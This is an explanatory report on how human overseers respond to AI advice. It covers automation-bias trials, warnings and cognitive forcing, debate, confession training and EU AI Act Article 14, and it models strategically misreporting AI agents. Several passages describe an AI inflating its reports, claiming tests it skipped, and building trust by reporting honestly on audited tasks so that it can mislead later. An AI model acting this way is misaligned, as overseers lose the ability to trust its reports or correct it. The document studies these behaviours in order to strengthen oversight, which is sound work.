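*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted the suggestions.

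The effect was still large after a course of this length. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Expertise in the task itself helps more, but experts are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, a wrong label from an AI led tutors to a wrong decision 66 percent of the time and online workers 76 percent of the time. Expertise makes errors easier to see, so it lowers s. Neither experiment gave the AI a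 motive to mislead, so we can learn little about α from them.

### Finding out the truth afterwards

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used four experiments to test whether people learn from repeated conversations with an adviser how much to trust it. People adjusted to the quality of the advice only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong in every previous round was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in interactive conversations where the person was already confident of the true answer.

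For a coding agent, the remedy would be to send bug reports and later audit results to the person who approved the work. Without them, even a very suspicious overseer can't learn how much the agent inflates its reports.

But a strategic AI could exploit this kind of learning. In the mammogram experiment, the system's first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. An agent could build trust in the same way by reporting honestly on the tasks it expects someone to audit, although random audits make this harder.

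### Warnings and forced reflection

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested whether warnings help users resist a manipulative chatbot. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, promoted brands or used other manipulative tactics at set points. For one group, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned the user whenever it detected a tactic. This group followed 53.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent for a group without warnings. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand had no clear effect.

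Another group received the same warnings but had to write a response to each one. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in aviation and medicine. The group that had to respond followed 63 percent of the recommendations, which isn't clearly different from the other two figures. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm from forcing.

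Poonsiriwong and colleagues also asked participants to flag manipulative replies. Four in five never flagged any, and the warnings didn't noticeably change this. The successful warnings therefore seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation, so the benefit might disappear if the warnings were removed.

The best-known form of cognitive forcing makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that, in single decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three forcing measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In an earlier experiment cited by the comparison of forcing functions, the versions that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

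Deciding first should also lead an overseer to put less weight on the AI's report, but a strategic AI can offset this by inflating its reports further, as long as the scale allows higher reports.

Accountability raises L, the overseer's own loss when she misses a false claim. The evidence comes from experiments with payments and is mixed. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer a question, but those given AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped declining. When no money was at stake, they were right 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for people without the AI. Paying for accuracy partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know. By contrast, a possible £6 bonus made no difference in Recchia and colleagues' first study, although participants could earn it only if an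 AI improved by imitating their questions. A higher L gives an overseer a reason to check claims, but it can't help her detect an error she doesn't understand.

### Rejecting correct output

Much of what looks like healthy scepticism is indiscriminate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of decisions, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 percent and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. They rejected correct advice more often partly because the AI was right about three times in four. They rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the correct advice, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

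The researchers tested four versions of an interface that presented the advice differently. From the first version to the last, acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56 to 65 percent, and acceptance of correct advice rose from 68 to 77 percent. Wrong advice was therefore about 83 percent as likely to be accepted as correct advice in both versions. An interface that only makes people more or less likely to accept advice barely changes what an AI loses by giving wrong advice.

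The same person can be both too trusting and too distrustful of an AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had first chosen correctly switched to an AI's wrong suggestion about a third of the time. People who had first chosen wrongly kept their answer about half the time when the AI was right.

Even a remedy that reduces overseers' credulity may leave an AI better off misreporting. In the approve-or-reject game, an AI that always claims "good" wins more approvals than an honest AI that is believed, as long as overseers accept the claim more often than the work is good. If a warning lowers acceptance from 72 to 54 percent, as in the chatbot experiment, honesty becomes the better policy for an AI whose work is good between 54 and 72 percent of the time, but an AI whose work is good less than 54 percent of the time still gains by misreporting.

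### When does suspicion make reports less informative?

The warning from Ottaviani and Squintani that teaching suspicion can backfire depends on conditions that many real cases don't meet.

The most important is that the AI must dislike too much reliance, which rules out an agent that scores a point for every approval.

The perverse effect also requires the AI to change how it reports. A course at one company alters α for that company's reviewers, but it won't by itself affect a model trained on the reactions of millions of other users. The model's reporting would change only if the developer retrained it on the new reactions, or if the model could detect that its audience had changed.

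The warning also assumes that the scale has a top and that the equilibrium is the inflated, revealing one. Ottaviani and Squintani establish this equilibrium only for a bias that is small relative to the scale and to the credulous share.

So the warning is a poor reason to withhold training from people who supervise an approval-seeking agent. It gives more reason for caution when an AI adapts to its overseers and shares most of their goals, where reducing b is safer.

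### Explanations and cheaper checks

In the inspection game, the equilibrium share of false claims is proportional to the resources a check takes, so cutting those resources to a fifth also cuts the share of false claims to a fifth.

An AI's explanations often don't make its answers easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task without help. Other work they cite found that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, even wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to corroborate, and that explanations do not consistently help.

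Suppose a coding agent writes that it fixed a crash by validating the user's input. A reviewer has to read the code to check this explanation. If the agent instead supplies a test that crashes on the old version and passes on the new one, she can run it in seconds. The test helps against a strategic agent only if she can tell that it tests the right thing, so a test that somebody else wrote beforehand is better evidence.

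Overseers can also reduce the work of checking by having a program do it, like the classifier that caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did.

### Assistants that argue

When an answer is too hard to check directly, a second AI could point out its weaknesses, or two AIs could argue opposite sides while a person judges. The second method, called debate, relies on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones.

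In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had half of the participants read one argument for each of the two possible answers, both written by the model, before questioning it. These participants were less inclined to follow the model. Their odds on the model's own answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They got 73 percent of answers right and the others got 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75 percent the model scored alone.

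The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. They cite a similar result by Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker language models as judges and found that debate helped when the stronger model was wrong and hurt when it was right. Recchia and colleagues saw no such loss of accuracy, but their participants' probability estimates became less accurate overall because the participants now doubted a model that was usually right. An AI that misreports on purpose would be wrong more often than one time in four, so the cases where debate helps would matter more.

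More help can also make judges less accurate. In the second study, GPT-4 wrote some participants a list of questions to research to help them check its answer. Experts thought every list for a wrong answer had at least one item that would point a layperson in the right direction. But the lists didn't improve accuracy, and in the first wave, participants with lists were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without. Many items were about parts of the answer that were true, and confirming these may have used up participants' time or made them more confident.

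Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a single AI argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The stronger the AI, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate they were. So a developer who improves an assistant's arguments without giving anyone a reason to contradict it may increase the share of false claims that people accept.

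Some earlier successes may not carry over to stronger or dishonest models. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in which people helped by an AI beat both the AI alone and unassisted people. Part of the advantage probably came from people who already knew answers that the model didn't, which will happen less often as models improve. In Recchia and colleagues' own first study, many participants who overcame a wrong answer had got the model to contradict itself, which a competent deceiver would avoid doing.

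### Paying for a separate confession

When an agent describes good and bad work in the same words, even a sophisticated overseer can't tell from the report which is which. The reports will distinguish good work from bad again only if what the agent gains by reporting changes.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises an approach by Joglekar and colleagues, which OpenAI published in 2025. The model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. After this training, the models rarely failed to disclose misbehaviour in their confessions.

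The separation matters because a penalty for admitted failure falls on the admission. Suppose a coding agent has claimed to run a test that it skipped. A confession that the grader considers honest earns H, confessing reduces the agent's other rewards by F, and the grader recognises a false denial with probability v. Confessing then brings in H − F, and denying brings in (1 − v)H on average. The agent does better to confess if

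v > F/H

With H = 1 and a deduction of F = 0.6 for every admitted fault, the grader has to catch more than 60 percent of false denials. If admitting a fault doesn't reduce the agent's other rewards, F is zero and any chance of being caught is enough. If the developer doesn't reward honesty and only punishes the failures that the agent reports, H is zero and the agent learns to stay silent. The condition is equivalent to the inspection threshold g/(g + P), where g = F is the gain from a successful denial and P = H − F is the loss from an exposed one.

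The grader has to reward accuracy rather than confession itself, or the agent will learn to invent faults. The grader also needs some independent evidence of what happened, because rewarding confessions for sounding frank will only train the agent to sound frank, whether or not its confessions are true.

Even after a perfect confession, the agent in the example has told the user that it ran the test. Its training may still reward that claim, so the bias b in its main report hasn't changed. The confession protects the user only if somebody reads it and acts on it. But once overseers reject work because of what the agent confesses, and the developer trains the next version on those rejections, F is no longer zero. The developer has to keep the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the main report, which gets harder as confessions become more useful.

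In related work, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden goals that the researchers had given them. Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation can improve its reports about itself. *Split Personality Training* trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to do the honest reporting. The adapter is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't make the model worse at its task, as training could if the same weights produced both the answer and the confession.

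Giving an adapter its own reward resembles separating research analysts from investment bankers, which Kartik and colleagues discuss, except that the adapter still depends on the network that did the work. To reduce b in the main report, a developer would have to change how training scores that report. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and suggest reward functions that account for unwarranted certainty. In the previous section's selection model, this means raising h, the approval rate of honest admissions, as well as lowering a, the acceptance rate of false claims.

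### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the article also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

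These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Other high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), likewise has the Act taking full effect in 2028. The human oversight duties in the eight areas stay the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only delayed the duties. An ordinary coding agent falls outside the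 eight areas, so Article 14 will usually not cover it.

Awareness alone does not solve strategic misreporting. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about the weaknesses of language models, and planted errors still misled them. Learning about her own automation bias may persuade an overseer to put less weight on a report, but she needs to know the AI's incentives to decide how much to subtract from it. Awareness also doesn't help an overseer who already distrusts the AI but lacks the time to check its reports.

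The parts of Article 14 about interpreting and overriding output could do more to discourage misreporting, because a provider might comply by making reports easy to verify. But the article sets no minimum rate of checking and doesn't require providers to tell overseers what the system's training rewarded. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators can't enforce rules on over-reliance without precise measures of when and where it occurs. One such measure would be the share of planted false reports that overseers accept in their normal work, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test this.
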